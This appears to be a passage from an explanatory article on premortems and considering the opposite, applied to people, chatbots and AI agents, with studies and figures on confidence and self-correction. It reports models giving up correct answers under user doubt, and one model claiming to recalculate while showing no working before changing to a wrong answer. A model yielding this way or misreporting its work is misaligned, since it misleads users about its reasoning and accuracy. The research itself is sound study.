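These experiments were about events that had already happened, but the effect also appears when people predict their own results. Sanna and Schwarz (2004), in *Integrating Temporal Biases*, asked 227 students about a real exam. A few minutes before it, students who had listed nothing rated their chances of success at 7.0 on an 11-point scale. Those who had listed 3 reasons they might do well gave 8.2, and those asked for 12 reasons they might do badly gave 8.0. Trying to think of many reasons for failure therefore raised confidence about as much as listing a few reasons for success.

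Four weeks before the exam, students also predicted their studying, on a measure in days that combined how early they would finish with how much they would do. Students who made no list scored 4.4, while classmates asked just before the exam reported only 0.3. Listing 3 ways to do badly lowered the prediction to a much more realistic 1.1, but listing 12 left it at 4.5. With only about 11 students per group, the exact figures are unreliable, but the pattern fits the explanation.

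The danger probably comes from making one person keep listing reasons after running out of ideas. A premortem can produce dozens of reasons, but Klein's procedure sets no quota, and the long list combines many short ones. The volunteers who filled in Koriat and colleagues' table had no target either. A team can reduce the danger by estimating the plan's chances after everyone has written two or three reasons, then extending the list as far as it likes to find things to fix.

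### Matching the request to the task

Nobody seems to have compared these requests on real plans, so the last row of this table is extrapolated from results on quizzes, sports and exams.

| Task | What to ask | How much to ask for | What to avoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no judgment that can still change | "Suppose the other answer is right. Why?" | One or two reasons | A rival answer that the person finds absurd |
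| Yes-or-no judgment where only the confidence is in question | "What don't you know that would help settle this?" | Two missing facts | Relying on beginners to notice what is missing |
| Numerical estimate | Before any number is written down: "Why might the figure in your head be wrong?" | A few reasons, then a second estimate to average with the first, preferably from someone else | Asking for a second-best guess, or using probability boxes to make someone less sure |
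| Plan | "The plan has failed. What is the most believable cause, and what has nobody checked?" | Two or three causes per person, then the probability, then as many more as the team can find | A quota of ten reasons per person |

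## Asking a language model whether its answer could be wrong

Researchers can save a conversation just after a language model has answered, ask in one copy whether the answer could be wrong, add nothing to another, and compare the two replies. The model remembers nothing from one copy to the next, which allows a comparison that is impossible with a person. For questions with known answers, the comparison shows how often asking the model to doubt its answer corrects a mistake and how often it causes one.

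### Reading a model's confidence

The simplest way to learn how confident a model is in an answer is to ask it for a percentage or a phrase such as "almost certain". Researchers can also use the probabilities the model gives to every possible next token (a word or part of a word) as it writes. If it has to answer A, B, C or D and gives "B" a probability of 0.85, researchers treat that as 85% confidence. They can also ask the same question many times with some randomness in the replies. An answer that appears in eight out of ten replies gets a confidence of 80%.

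A model's stated confidence can differ from the probability it gives its answer. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) gave four models 1,000 factual questions with four options each. They recorded the token probability of each answer, then showed the model its answer in a separate request and asked it to choose one of ten levels of confidence. The stated levels separated right answers from wrong ones less well than the token probabilities did. But when the researchers let the models decline to answer, the two measures together predicted which questions a model would decline better than token probabilities alone.

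A model's confidence also depends on wording that has little to do with the question. In *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026), particular phrases in a model's written reasoning shifted its confidence, and suppressing them improved calibration without reducing accuracy.

A follow-up such as "Could you be wrong?" may change a model's reply by bringing out knowledge that the first answer left out, since a request for objections prompts the model to produce them. Or it may work as a hint that the answer should change. Developers train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their replies, and Saadat and Nemzer (2026), in *Certainty robustness*, suggest that raters may reward replies that politely back down. The model would then apologise and change its answer whether or not the answer was wrong. If the question mainly brings out knowledge, it should change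 wrong answers much more often than right ones, whereas if it mainly works as a hint, it should change right answers too.

### Three replies to "Could you be wrong?"

In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) took the question from research on people, including work on the premortem, and asked it of ChatGPT-4o after three answers.

In one case, he told the model to assign "Sara" or "John" to each of 14 words. It assigned Sara to all seven words about home and family and John to all seven about work. When he asked whether it could be wrong, it replied that it had followed traditional gender stereotypes and offered to redo the list.

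Another question concerned a disorder of the Glianorex, an organ that other researchers had made up to see whether models admit ignorance. The options included "I don't know or cannot answer", but ChatGPT chose a description of a patient. After the follow-up, it pointed out that the disorder seemed to be fictional. Hills then invented a disease, in case the Glianorex was in the training data, and the model recognised that one as fictional too.

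Finally, he asked about the "too much choice" effect, the popular idea that people who face many options choose less often or are less happy with their choice. ChatGPT explained the effect and the evidence for it, but left out a review of 50 experiments that found an average effect of practically zero. It mentioned the controversy only after the follow-up question.

The reply about too much choice is the most useful of the three because it gives the reader something specific to look up. But Hills picked questions whose first answers he already knew were lacking, didn't try the follow-up on sound answers, and measured neither accuracy nor calibration. Two of the replies he prints begin "Yes, I could be wrong", which is true of any answer. He ran each case more than ten times with similar results, and got comparable replies from three other companies' models. This shows that the question reliably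 produces objections, but not that the objections are better when the answer is bad.

Hills also suggests repeating the question until the model runs out of criticisms. One bias that interested him, a preference for harmful inaction over harmful action, came up only after he repeated the question. Long lists of objections can backfire with people. Models may not share this weakness, but the reader of a long list still has to work out which objections matter.

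### Right answers lost and wrong answers repaired

Saadat and Nemzer gave four models 200 difficult maths and reasoning questions, then replied "Are you sure?" to every answer, right or wrong. In a separate copy of the conversation, they replied "You are wrong!" instead.

| Model | Right at first (of 200) | "Are you sure?": right answers lost | "Are you sure?": wrong answers repaired | "You are wrong!": right answers lost | "You are wrong!": wrong answers repaired |
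|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 169 | 2 | 7 | 14 | 11 |
| GPT-5.2 | 133 | 72 | 6 | 30 | 11 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 131 | 9 | 10 | 93 | 11 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 73 | 6 | 12 | 14 | 18 |

When challenged, the models corrected between 6 and 18 wrong answers in every case, but they also gave up between 2 and 93 right ones. GPT-5.2 gave up more than half of its right answers when the user sounded doubtful but kept most of them when the user flatly contradicted it, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the reverse.

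A little algebra shows when such a question is worth asking. Suppose a model is right on a share *p* of questions, gives up a share *a* of its right answers when challenged, and repairs a share *r* of its wrong ones. Then

accuracy after the challenge = p × (1 − a) + (1 − p) × r

Asking "Are you sure?" raises a model's accuracy only if *p*, the share of first answers that are right, is below r / (a + r), where *a* is the share of right answers the model abandons when asked and *r* is the share of wrong answers it corrects. Gemini 3 Pro abandoned 1.2% of its right answers and corrected 22.6% of its wrong ones, so the question improves its accuracy as long as fewer than 95% of its first answers are right. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the limit is about 68%, and since it started at 65.5%, it gained one answer. For GPT-5.2 the limit is 14%, so the question would help only on problems so hard that the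 model nearly always gets them wrong. These limits assume that *a* and *r* stay the same as questions get harder, which is unlikely to be exactly true.

Saadat and Nemzer also asked each model for its confidence from 1 to 100, adding that number to its score if the answer was right and subtracting it if the answer was wrong. Gemini 3 Pro scored highest, at 13,795, which they read as a sign that it was more confident in its right answers. But a model that gave 100 every time and got 169 questions right and 31 wrong would have scored 13,800, so the score can't show that Gemini could distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. Its responses when challenged are better evidence, since it changed 7 of its 31 wrong answers and only 2 of its 169 right ones.

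Small models do worse. In *No Usable Linear "Capitulation Direction" in Two Small LLMs*, Aamir and Bin Adil (2026) asked trivia questions of a Qwen model and a Llama model with one to one and a half billion parameters each. They then challenged each answer by expressing simple doubt, claiming to be an expert, claiming to be upset, or claiming that everyone else disagreed. The two models switched to a wrong answer in 42% and 43% of the cases where they had been right, and found the right answer in 12.5% and 14% of the cases where they had been wrong. Some imbalance is expected, because a trivia question has many wrong answers and only one right one. Simple doubt overturned the most right answers in the Qwen model (50%), while the claim to be upset overturned the most in the Llama model (52%), so a wording that is harmless with one model may not be with another.

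Aamir and Bin Adil also found a problem with grading such replies by searching them for the correct answer. If the correct answer was Mars, a program that did this would mark "You're right, it's not Mars, it's Venus" as correct. This method would have missed 18 to 24 percentage points of the reversals.

These results fit what Huang, Chen and colleagues argued in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet* (2023), that models of the time could not reliably fix their own reasoning without outside information. Some models have since become much better at this, but not all.

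### Recalculating or giving way

Some answers that change after a challenge would have changed without one. Huang and Zhang (2026), in *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy*, accounted for this by replaying each conversation with the user's challenge and again with that line deleted. They did this about 760,000 times with eleven models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. On long arithmetic problems, about a quarter of Claude Haiku 4.5's answers changed without a challenge. Saadat and Nemzer had no such control, so small differences in their results, such as 9 answers lost against 10 repaired, may be due to chance. Chance is much less likely to explain GPT-5.2's loss of 72.

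In the arithmetic problems, a model had to follow a small program through many rounds and judge whether the final value passed a threshold. Claude Sonnet 4.6 responded well to pressure. When the user stated the opposite answer fairly confidently, the rate at which it gave up wrong answers was 51 percentage points higher than the rate at which it gave up right ones. This was because challenges often led it to recalculate. It wrote out new calculations in 15% of its replies when it was not challenged, and in 70% to 91% under four of the six civil challenges. Under those four, 85% to 94% of the replies with calculations reached the correct answer.

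When the user disagreed, Claude Haiku 4.5 gave up right answers about 16 percentage points more often than wrong ones. In one exchange, it had correctly traced a program through 54 rounds, but after the user disagreed, it said it would recalculate, showed no calculation and gave a new, wrong value. Saying "Let me recalculate" is of little use to the user unless a calculation follows, and under the same challenge the model changed its answer in 98% of the replies that showed no working.

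Leaving the earlier working in the conversation can help a model keep a correct answer when challenged, but it can also make a wrong answer harder to correct. When Huang and Zhang placed a complete and correct derivation in Sonnet 4.6's earlier turn, challenges raised the rate at which it abandoned the answer by only 4 to 6 points, compared with 17 to 32 points when the turn held only the value and the verdict. A derivation with an error in one round also made the model less likely to abandon its wrong answer. Under two kinds of challenge, Sonnet 4.6 still corrected the faulty derivation in 57% and 38% of replies, and it abandoned the sound one in only 6% and 4%. The protection was less clear on new problems, and Haiku 4.5 did not show the same pattern.

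Huang and Zhang also used 240 short moral stories. They did not treat any verdict as the true one, so they measured only whether a model changed its verdict. They first had the model judge each story 21 times. Challenges changed verdicts about 40 points more often where those 21 verdicts had been divided than where they had all agreed. Agreement between repeated answers is therefore a fair but imperfect guide to which answers will change when challenged. For example, Claude Sonnet 5 judged all 21 times that pouring water on an open wound to clean it was acceptable, then called it wrong when a user said so.

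How easily a model backed down depended on the kind of pushback. In the eleven-model study's main group of ten, the ranking of models by how often they gave way to a user who stated the opposite opinion was practically unrelated to their ranking by how often they gave way to a user who merely disputed the answer, with an average correlation of −0.01.

### Giving the model an argument for the other answer

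Asking a model "Are you sure?" gives it no reason to change its answer, whereas asking it to suppose the other answer is right and explain why prompts it to come up with one. Nikeghbal, Kargaran and colleagues (2026) tested something close to this on seven models in *Who Flips?*. Each model wrote an argument for a wrong option on a multiple-choice question, then answered the question in a new conversation. If it answered correctly, the researchers showed it the argument and asked again.

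Qwen3.5-35B, the steadiest model, abandoned 17.5% of its right answers, GPT-5.1 abandoned 23%, and Llama 3.1 8B abandoned 97%. The length of the argument made little difference on average, but the rate varied widely by subject, from 21% in elementary mathematics to 81% in moral disputes. A model can check an argument about arithmetic by doing the calculation, whereas a plausible argument for the other side of a moral dispute is easy to write and hard to refute.

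Every model changed its answer more often when the researchers told it that it had written the argument itself, by 7 points on average and by as much as 19. This is a concern for considering the opposite, in which the model does write the argument itself and sees it in the same conversation. But Nikeghbal and colleagues never gave a model that was wrong an argument for the right answer, so their figures measure the harm a counterargument can do and not any good it can do. A full test would have the model argue for the most plausible alternative to each of its answers, right and wrong, and count the changes in both directions.

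*RAudit* (Chang and Geng, 2026) counted changes from right to wrong answers as well as from wrong to right, but the objections came from another model. This critic did not know the right answer and checked only whether each step of the reasoning supported the conclusion. In a maths test, a user's false hint cut Llama 3.3 70B's accuracy from 96.2% to 90.2%, and the critic's comments brought it back to 96.6%. Most of that gain undid damage from the hint, so it is weak evidence that criticism corrects mistakes the model makes by itself. With the older GPT-3.5, an authoritative tone from the critic made the model abandon right answers more often and did not improve its accuracy.

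Asking a language model to rate its confidence again is not a reliable way to detect that it has switched from a right answer to a wrong one. In *Most LLM Conformity Needs No Speaker* (2026), models that gave up a right answer under pressure assigned the wrong answer an average probability of 0.92. Before the pressure, they had assigned 0.90 to the right answer and 0.06 to the wrong one.

### Debating an assigned side

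Language models can become more confident after reading opposing arguments. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) staged 60 debates between ten models on six policy questions. Each debate had an opening, a rebuttal and a closing speech, and after each speech the models privately rated their chance of winning. The average rating rose from 72.9% after the openings to 83.3% after the closings, although each model had by then read its opponent's earlier speeches. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended with ratings above 75%, even though their true chances must add up to 100%.

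This is good evidence of overconfidence but weaker evidence of how models respond to objections. The researchers assigned the sides, so a model was not defending an answer it had reached itself. It rated its chance of winning, not whether its side was right. It also gave each rating right after its own speech and before seeing the opponent's speech for that round, so its confidence may have risen partly because it had just read its own latest arguments unopposed. The closest human parallel is the lawyers who predicted the results of their own cases. Researchers could check those predictions against the outcomes, but the debates had no reliable verdicts because the AI judges disagreed with one another and sometimes with themselves.

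A difference in skill between the debaters doesn't explain the increase, because average confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2% when models debated copies of themselves. When the researchers also told the models that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, average confidence started at 50% and still rose to 57.1%.

Prasad and Nguyen then told the models to consider both why they would win and why their opponent could. Confidence rose more slowly, from 67.0% to 70.1%, but the two sides' estimates still added up to about 140%. Without verdicts, it is unclear whether the losing models became more doubtful than the winning ones.

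The debater is stubborn and the chatbot gives in to "Are you sure?" probably because the debater's task is to defend a side, while the chatbot's is to help a user who has just expressed doubt. Kumaran, Fleming and colleagues (2025), in *How Overconfidence in Initial Choices and Underconfidence Under Criticism Modulate Change*, found both tendencies in the same three models. The models were too confident in an answer they had already chosen and reluctant to change it, but they also gave too much weight to advice that contradicted it.

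### Taking the model's own answer out of view

Another approach leaves out the doubting question and changes what the model sees when it states its confidence. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed a model an answer as if the user had written it, which lowered the model's confidence. For comparison, they put answer options in the model's own turn of the conversation, including ones it might never have chosen. The effect therefore comes from who appears to have written the answer, not from any memory of having worked it out. It also appeared in GPT-5.2, with a confidence gap of 8 to 22 points, and in maths problems and open questions with no list of options.

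Presenting the answer as the user's lowered the models' calibration error by between 0.10 and 0.26 on average, depending on how the researchers asked for confidence. Most of this looks like a uniform shift, since confidence was lower for right and wrong answers alike. However, some wrong answers got almost no confidence when they appeared as the user's but as much as 60% when they appeared as the model's own, which suggests that the change may also help to separate right answers from wrong ones. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues did not report AUROC, so it is unclear how much it helps. The models also remained far too confident. Their confidence in the four options of a question should add up to 100%, but even with the user's label it came to between 135% and 243%, depending on the method.

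Xu, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Do Language Models Mirror Human Confidence?*, showed three models ten science questions at a time and asked how many they could answer correctly, without asking for the answers. The models answered the questions in a separate request. The table gives the average calibration error, in percentage points, across nine sets of questions ranging from high-school to expert level.

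| Model | Confidence stated with each answer | Ten answers, then an estimate of how many are right | Estimate only, no answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 70B | 27.0 | 24.7 | 14.5 |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 33.2 | 38.7 | 13.8 |
| GPT-4o | 23.2 | 17.9 | 13.2 |

The middle column is the fairest comparison because it also uses groups of ten and differs only in having the models write out their answers. Leaving out the answers helped Claude 3 Sonnet a great deal and GPT-4o only modestly. A method that asked each question three times and considered how closely the answers agreed did worst with all three models. Three attempts are probably too few, since a model that makes the same mistake three times looks certain.

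Much of the improvement again came from lower confidence everywhere. On expert questions, where the models had been far too confident, calibration error fell sharply. On college biology, where Llama 3 70B got 90% right, its calibration error rose from 1.4 to 17.1 because its confidence was now too low. Only GPT-4o's confidence became clearly more sensitive to how hard the questions were.

An estimate of how many of ten answers are right also doesn't show a user which ones to check. It measures how hard the questions look, not whether a particular answer is right. *CALIBER* (2026), from Cohere Labs, treats these as separate skills and trains a model in both. The model learns to predict how often it would solve a problem before it starts reasoning, and whether its answer is correct after it gives one. On one set of maths problems, its calibration error was half that of the best method that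 asks for only one estimate. Someone using an ordinary chatbot can copy the idea by asking for an estimate before the answer and another after it. A low first estimate is a reason to check the answer, whatever the second one is.

### Naming the mistake to look for

Lord and colleagues found that telling people to be fair did less than telling them which error to look for. Work on anchoring in models suggests something similar, though the evidence is thin. Valencia-Clavijo (2025), in *Anchors in the Machine*, found that a number in the prompt (the anchor) usually pulled the answers of six open models towards it, by amounts that varied widely between models. In *The Long Road to the Same Answer* (2026), giving models more room to reason did not reduce this pull. Asking them to restate the anchor before they answered reduced it on all five test questions, but one model moved the other way and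 the overall effect was too small to rule out chance. Restating the anchor at least directs attention to the likely source of the error, though it is not the same as giving reasons against it.

For an arithmetic or logic problem, the best-supported follow-up is to ask the model to work through the problem again, because Sonnet 4.6's repairs came mostly from replies that recalculated. Suppose a model tells a shopkeeper that a loan will cost £4,120 in interest. Asking "Are you sure?" invites a guess at what the shopkeeper wants to hear. A safer method is to open a new conversation, restate the loan terms without the £4,120, and ask for the interest with every step written out. If the new figure is £3,880, the shopkeeper can show the model both calculations, without saying which came first or which looks better, and ask where they diverge. Nobody seems to have tested this exact sequence, but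 it keeps the user's doubt and the model's bias toward its own answer out of the conversation, and it identifies a line of arithmetic that the shopkeeper can check by hand.

Factual answers are harder to check than calculations because the model has nothing to recalculate. Asking what evidence would contradict the answer, as Hills in effect did with the too-much-choice effect, can turn up a study or a date to look up. Until someone looks it up, the objection is just another answer from the same model and deserves no more trust than the first.

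## Asking AI agents to imagine failure before they act

A wrong answer in a chat does little harm until somebody relies on it, but an agent's mistakes can take effect immediately. It is too late to ask "Could you be wrong?" once the agent has paid the wrong person or deleted the wrong folder. Several research groups have therefore had agents look for ways a plan or proposed action could fail before carrying it out.

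### What agents expect before they start

Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025), in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, measured how well models judge their own chances without being asked to imagine failure. They showed models from Meta, OpenAI and Anthropic 1,140 Python programming tasks and asked them to estimate their percentage chance of solving each one before attempting it. They warned the models that a failure would be very costly and told them to consider their chances carefully. Every model still overestimated its success rate. Most gave somewhat higher chances to the tasks they could solve, so their AUROC was above 0.5. Larger and newer models were generally no better at this, although overconfidence fell steadily among the Claude models as they became more capable.

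In a second experiment, the tasks became paid contracts. A model earned $1 for correct code, lost $1 for faulty code, and could decline. The researchers chose the tasks so that each model could solve half of them, so accepting everything would earn nothing on average. A model that accepted only the tasks it could solve would average 50 cents per contract offered. Each model saw nine contracts in a row and could still see its earlier code, decisions and results.

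Even after nine contracts, every model's average estimate was above 50%. GPT-4.1 kept accepting almost as many contracts as before and made roughly zero profit. Claude Sonnet 3.5 was accepting only about half by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. But its AUROC did not improve, so it had become more selective without getting better at telling the two kinds of task apart.

Lowering all of a model's confidence estimates by the same amount can raise its earnings without making it better at telling which contracts it can do. Suppose a model earns $1 for each contract it completes, loses $1 for each it fails, and accepts any contract it gives more than a 60% chance of success. It can do five of ten contracts. It gives a 90% chance to four of those five and to two that it can't do, and a 75% chance to the other four. It accepts all ten and makes nothing. If every estimate falls by 20 points,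 it accepts only the six contracts now at 70%, succeeds on four and earns $2. AUROC is 0.70 in both cases because the order of the estimates hasn't changed.

A uniform shift can therefore improve decisions if the assessor already ranks the cases roughly right and has been accepting too many of them. The user could get the same $2 by telling the model to accept only contracts it rates above 80%, without asking it to doubt itself. Barkan and colleagues found that the models' decisions were largely consistent with the probabilities they stated, but the models lost money because those probabilities were too high.

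Starting work on a task doesn't reliably correct the estimate either. In a third experiment, ten models tried to repair faults in real software, with up to 70 tool calls per task, and estimated their chances of success after each call. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less so. In the early steps, the Sonnet models' estimates got better at distinguishing the tasks they would solve from the ones they would not, but later they became worse at this than at the start. Their confidence rose quickly on the tasks they would solve, but it also rose gradually on the others.

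These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the experiments did not include a premortem. The results do suggest holding one after an agent has looked at the problem but before it has done most of the work, because that is when a Sonnet agent's estimate was most informative.

### Four ways to look for trouble in advance

A human team doing a premortem has to think of the causes of failure itself. Researchers working with agents usually give them more help.

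In *PreFlect*, Wang, Cao and colleagues (2026) give the agent a list of mistakes to look for. To make the list, they ran an agent three times on each of 100 research questions and kept the 32 questions that it got right on some runs and wrong on others. A language model compared the runs to find where the failed ones went wrong. After merging the explanations and discarding one category by hand, the researchers had three types of planning error: not checking an answer against every condition in the question, relying on search snippets without reading the pages, and continuing to use a tool that keeps failing. One question was about an actor from *Sleepy Hollow* who was also in the final six Harry Potter films. On one run, the agent settled on Richard Griffiths, who was in *Sleepy Hollow* but only some of those six films.

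When the agent gets a new task, it drafts a plan, and a separate copy of the model reviews it. The reviewer sees the task, the plan, the available tools, a summary of what the agent has done so far and the list of errors. It must answer "pass" or "fail", name at most two errors, quote evidence and explain how each error would affect the result. If the plan fails, a second prompt contains examples of runs that avoided the error and runs that didn't, with an instruction to revise the plan. An agent that gets stuck can request a new plan, which the reviewer also checks.

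In one task, the agent had spent 14 steps looking for a website that no longer existed. It then proposed to get a picture of the site's banner from the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The reviewer objected that the browsing tool could not fetch images. The revised plan was to read the archived page's source text instead, which led the agent to a list of symbols containing the answer. The objection was useful because it applied to one step of one plan and made clear what to change.

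Lu, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *SIMMER*, have a model check its plan for errors as it writes. The model lists every action needed to cook a dish in a simulated kitchen, and a program then runs the plan and records the errors. Some errors stop the cooking immediately, such as trying to pick up an egg while holding a bowl. Others are latent, meaning that nothing seems wrong at the time, such as slicing raw chicken and then using the same board for salad. In their method, counterfactual foresight, the model predicts how each action will change the kitchen, checks for hazards and impossible steps, and revises the action if it finds any. In its ordinary plan for one dish, GPT-5.4 handled raw bacon before bread and left the stove on. With foresight, it handled the bread first and switched off the stove before serving.

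*Action Verification Through Conjecture and Refutation for Language Model Agents* (Heo et al., 2026) starts from the problem that a wrong action can pass every check that looks for supporting evidence. Suppose a user asks an agent to split last night's dinner bill among the people who came. The agent confirms the total and reads the guest list on the invitation. Both seem fine, but one guest had cancelled by text message, so the agent would bill someone who wasn't there.

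In this method, the agent has to look for evidence against any action that would change something, such as a payment request. It first writes down what the action should achieve, for example that everyone who ate pays an equal share. It then lists specific ways the action could be wrong and links each to the piece of code that would contain the error. For example, the list of payers might include someone who stayed at home. The agent can look for evidence only after finishing the list, either by rereading what it has already seen or by searching the user's messages without changing anything. It has to mark each suspicion as true, false or impossible to settle before acting. If any suspicion is true, the agent drops the action and drafts another.

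The list comes before the search because a model that raises and checks concerns at the same time tends to raise only those it expects to resolve easily, according to earlier work that Oh and colleagues cite. They compare their rule to scientists registering their hypotheses before collecting data. The silent writing in Klein's premortem has a similar purpose.

An agent can also fail to imagine a problem because it doesn't know how a particular website or program behaves. In *Steering Black-Box Large Language Model Agents with Pitfall Anticipation World Model*, Wang, Ding and colleagues (2026) trained a second model to warn the agent about such problems. The training examples came from tasks the agent had tried three times. A language model compared successful runs with failed ones and marked the steps where the failures began. The researchers then trained the second model further to help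 the agent succeed at the task. When the agent proposes an action, the second model either lets it pass or describes a failure it predicts some steps ahead. After a warning, the agent can keep or change its action.

### Results and costs

| Method | Agent and test | Without it | With it | Extra cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan review with a list of errors | GPT-4.1, 165 research tasks | 46% solved | 58% solved | 18% more in model fees ($54.48 against $46.31) |
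| Counterfactual foresight | GPT-5.4, 100 cooking plans | 13% free of errors, 2.86 errors per plan | 54% free of errors, 0.81 per plan | Checks before every action, but about a 25th of the cost of an agent that sees the result of each step |
| Conjecture and refutation | Qwen3.5-27B, 417 hard tasks in simulated phone and web apps | 58% completed | 85% completed | At least three more replies from the model per action that changes something |
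| Trained warning model | Claude Sonnet 4.5, simulated science tasks | 55% completed | 79% completed | Training a second model, and another reply from the agent after each warning |

These gains are large, but the rows come from different agents and tests, so they don't show which method is best. The comparisons within each paper are better evidence of why the methods work.

Much of the benefit of the plan review came from its list of errors. Without the list, the agent solved 50% of the tasks, about the same as with two older techniques in which the agent criticises its own attempts afterwards. A general request to find flaws in a plan therefore achieved little, much as telling people to be fair did less than telling them what to look for. Replanning mattered about as much as the list, since the agent solved 52% of the tasks without it. With 165 tasks, each percentage point is fewer than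 two tasks, so the small differences between these versions mean little.

In the kitchen tasks, predicting the effects of each action and checking for hazards reduced different kinds of errors. Prediction alone cut GPT-5.4's immediate errors from 1.75 per plan to 0.69 but left latent errors at about 1.1. Hazard checks alone halved latent errors and barely changed immediate ones. Agents that could watch the result of each step made only 0.06 immediate errors per plan, but they made more latent errors than GPT-5.4 did when it wrote the whole plan without seeing any results. Feedback doesn't reveal problems such as a contaminated board, so agents that get feedback still need to think ahead.

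When GPT-5.4 checked each step as it wrote, 54% of its plans were free of errors, compared with 35% when it drafted the whole plan and then reviewed it against a checklist. Foresight needs a capable model, though. Llama 3.3 70B's average number of errors per plan fell from 6.53 to 5.30, but all 100 of its plans still contained at least one.

The best evidence for having agents look for reasons against an action, instead of reasons for it, comes from Oh and colleagues. They compared their method, conjecture and refutation, with ACCORD, which lets an action proceed once the agent has found evidence that the conditions for it hold. Conjecture and refutation completed 85% of the hard tasks, while ACCORD completed 64% in their runs and 70% in its developers' report. The gap was wider with the model's extended reasoning switched off, when conjecture and refutation completed 82% and ACCORD 55%.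 Koriat and colleagues found the same pattern in people, who benefited from writing a reason against their answer but not from writing a reason for it. However, the two methods differ in more than the direction of the search, because conjecture and refutation also makes the agent state its aim and finish its list before it searches.

In a preliminary study, the warning model's designers trained a model to describe what would happen next, whether good or bad, and checked whether warnings in particular changed what the agent did. Warnings of failure made up 77% of the descriptions that led the agent to change its action, compared with 29% of those that did not. Passing on only the warnings kept nearly all the benefit and, on the science tasks, cut the average number of calls to the agent from 36.5 per task to 26.7.

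But changing an agent's actions more often doesn't necessarily improve its results. On a set of web-browsing tasks, descriptions of everything that would happen until the end of the task changed the agent's action most often, at 25% of steps. With these descriptions, the agent completed 71% of the tasks, slightly fewer than the 73% it completed without help. With the final version, which gives output only when it predicts a failure, the agent completed 80%.

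### Fewer failures or a truer estimate

The main results in all four papers are counts of completed tasks or errors. These counts show whether the agent fails less often, but not whether it predicts its failures better, and a method can improve one without the other.

Better work is easily mistaken for better self-assessment, as GPT-5.4's cooking plans show. Suppose the model had given each plan a 90% chance of being free of errors, both with and without foresight. Its overconfidence would have fallen from 77 points to 36 because the share of sound plans rose from 13% to 54%. Judging by that gap alone, a researcher would conclude that foresight had made the model more realistic, although its estimate had not changed. In Barkan and colleagues' contract experiment, by contrast, Sonnet 3.5 earned more by declining work, although the experiment gave it no new skill at writing code.

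With foresight, 46 of the 100 cooking plans still contain an error, and the user needs to know which ones.

The methods already produce information that might help with this. The plan reviewer marks each plan "pass" or "fail", and with GPT-4.1 it rejected 74% of them. That rate could be right, since the unaided agent solved fewer than half the tasks, but a reviewer that rejected plans at random could have the same rate. The agent revised the rejected plans before acting on them, so nobody knows how many would have failed. Running a random half of the rejected plans unrevised would show whether they do worse than the plans that passed.

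Conjecture and refutation discards a similar signal. If the agent can't settle a suspicion before acting, it goes ahead just as it would if it had ruled the suspicion out. This is sensible because waiting for certainty would stop most work, but an agent that acts with three unsettled suspicions is probably less likely to succeed than one with none. Asking the agent for its probability of success at that point would take one more question, and researchers could check the answers against the results.

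### Whether a model can name what its forecast depends on

In a premortem, the assessor has to guess where its own judgment is weak. In *Can LLMs Anticipate Their Cruxes?*, Reber, Reber and colleagues (2026) tested this ability directly in language models. They define a crux as a factual question on which a model's repeated forecasts of the same event disagree, and whose answer could change the forecast.

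The study used two sets of forecasts. The first covered 15 events from the public forecasting site Metaculus, such as whether Frontier Airlines would file for bankruptcy before May 2026. GPT-5 nano made about 30 forecasts of each event, running its own web searches each time. The second covered 59 games in March Madness, the American college basketball tournament. GPT-5.4 nano had three scouting reports on each team and forecast each game nine times, once for each way of pairing a report on one team with a report on the other. A model then compared the forecasts two at a time and listed the factual questions on which each pair disagreed.

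Separately, models tried to predict the answers to these questions without seeing any forecast. For the Metaculus events, GPT-5.4 received only the text of the question, in 11 different prompts, each sent five times. For the basketball games, GPT-5.4 nano received all the scouting reports and five other prompts.

To compare the predicted questions with those found in the forecasts, the researchers drew 25 from each list and grouped questions together if settling one would settle the other. They measured overlap as the share of groups that contained questions from both lists. Because many questions match no others, even two good lists would overlap only partly, so the researchers also calculated the overlap after randomly shuffling the labels "predicted" and "found".

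| Forecasts | Actual overlap | Overlap after shuffling | Cases below their own shuffle |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basketball | 13.4% | 39.2% | 55 of 59 games |
| Metaculus | 39.9% | 70.9% | 13 of 15 events |

An overlap below the shuffled baseline means that the predicted questions resemble each other more than they resemble the found ones. It doesn't mean that random questions would have done better, because both shuffled lists are made up partly of questions that came from the forecasts. Suppose five predicted questions and five found ones form four pairs and two singles. If no pair mixes the two kinds, the overlap is zero. Shuffling the labels gives each pair a 5 in 9 chance of containing one of each, so the expected overlap is 37%.

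For a game between Iowa State and Kentucky, the model predicted the question of whether free throws would be decisive. One question in the actual forecasts was whether Iowa State had forced 23 turnovers in an earlier game. For Frontier, the model predicted that the forecasts would depend on whether the airline kept enough cash. That did come up, but the forecasts also differed over a particular bankruptcy-risk score and the collapse of a rival, Spirit Airlines.

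The predicted questions were vaguer than the found ones, but this does not explain the gap. Only 32% of the predicted basketball questions stated a specific value, compared with 91% of the found ones. When the researchers asked for more specific questions, 97% of the predictions stated a value, but the overlap stayed at about 17%. The gap narrowed from 25 points to 16, but only because the more specific questions formed fewer groups that a shuffle could mix.

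Reading a single finished forecast and asking which facts it relied on worked much better. On the basketball games, those questions overlapped with the rest by 18.8%, against 25.1% after shuffling, and on Metaculus they did as well as the shuffle. The same model extracted both lists with nearly the same prompt, which may account for some of the similarity. Even so, it seems easier to find weak points in existing reasoning than to predict them from the question.

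Comparing many forecasts found the most and is cheap. Predicting the questions for one basketball game cost about 1.2 cents, and comparing all 36 pairs of forecasts cost 6 to 8 cents, not counting the cost of making the forecasts.

### What this says about the premortem

One of the 11 Metaculus prompts was a premortem. The model had to imagine that the event was over and that "The consensus forecast turned out to be badly wrong." It explained how the consensus could have been too high, then how it could have been too low, and turned these explanations into factual questions. Asking about both directions is a sensible change to Klein's procedure, because a forecast can err either way.

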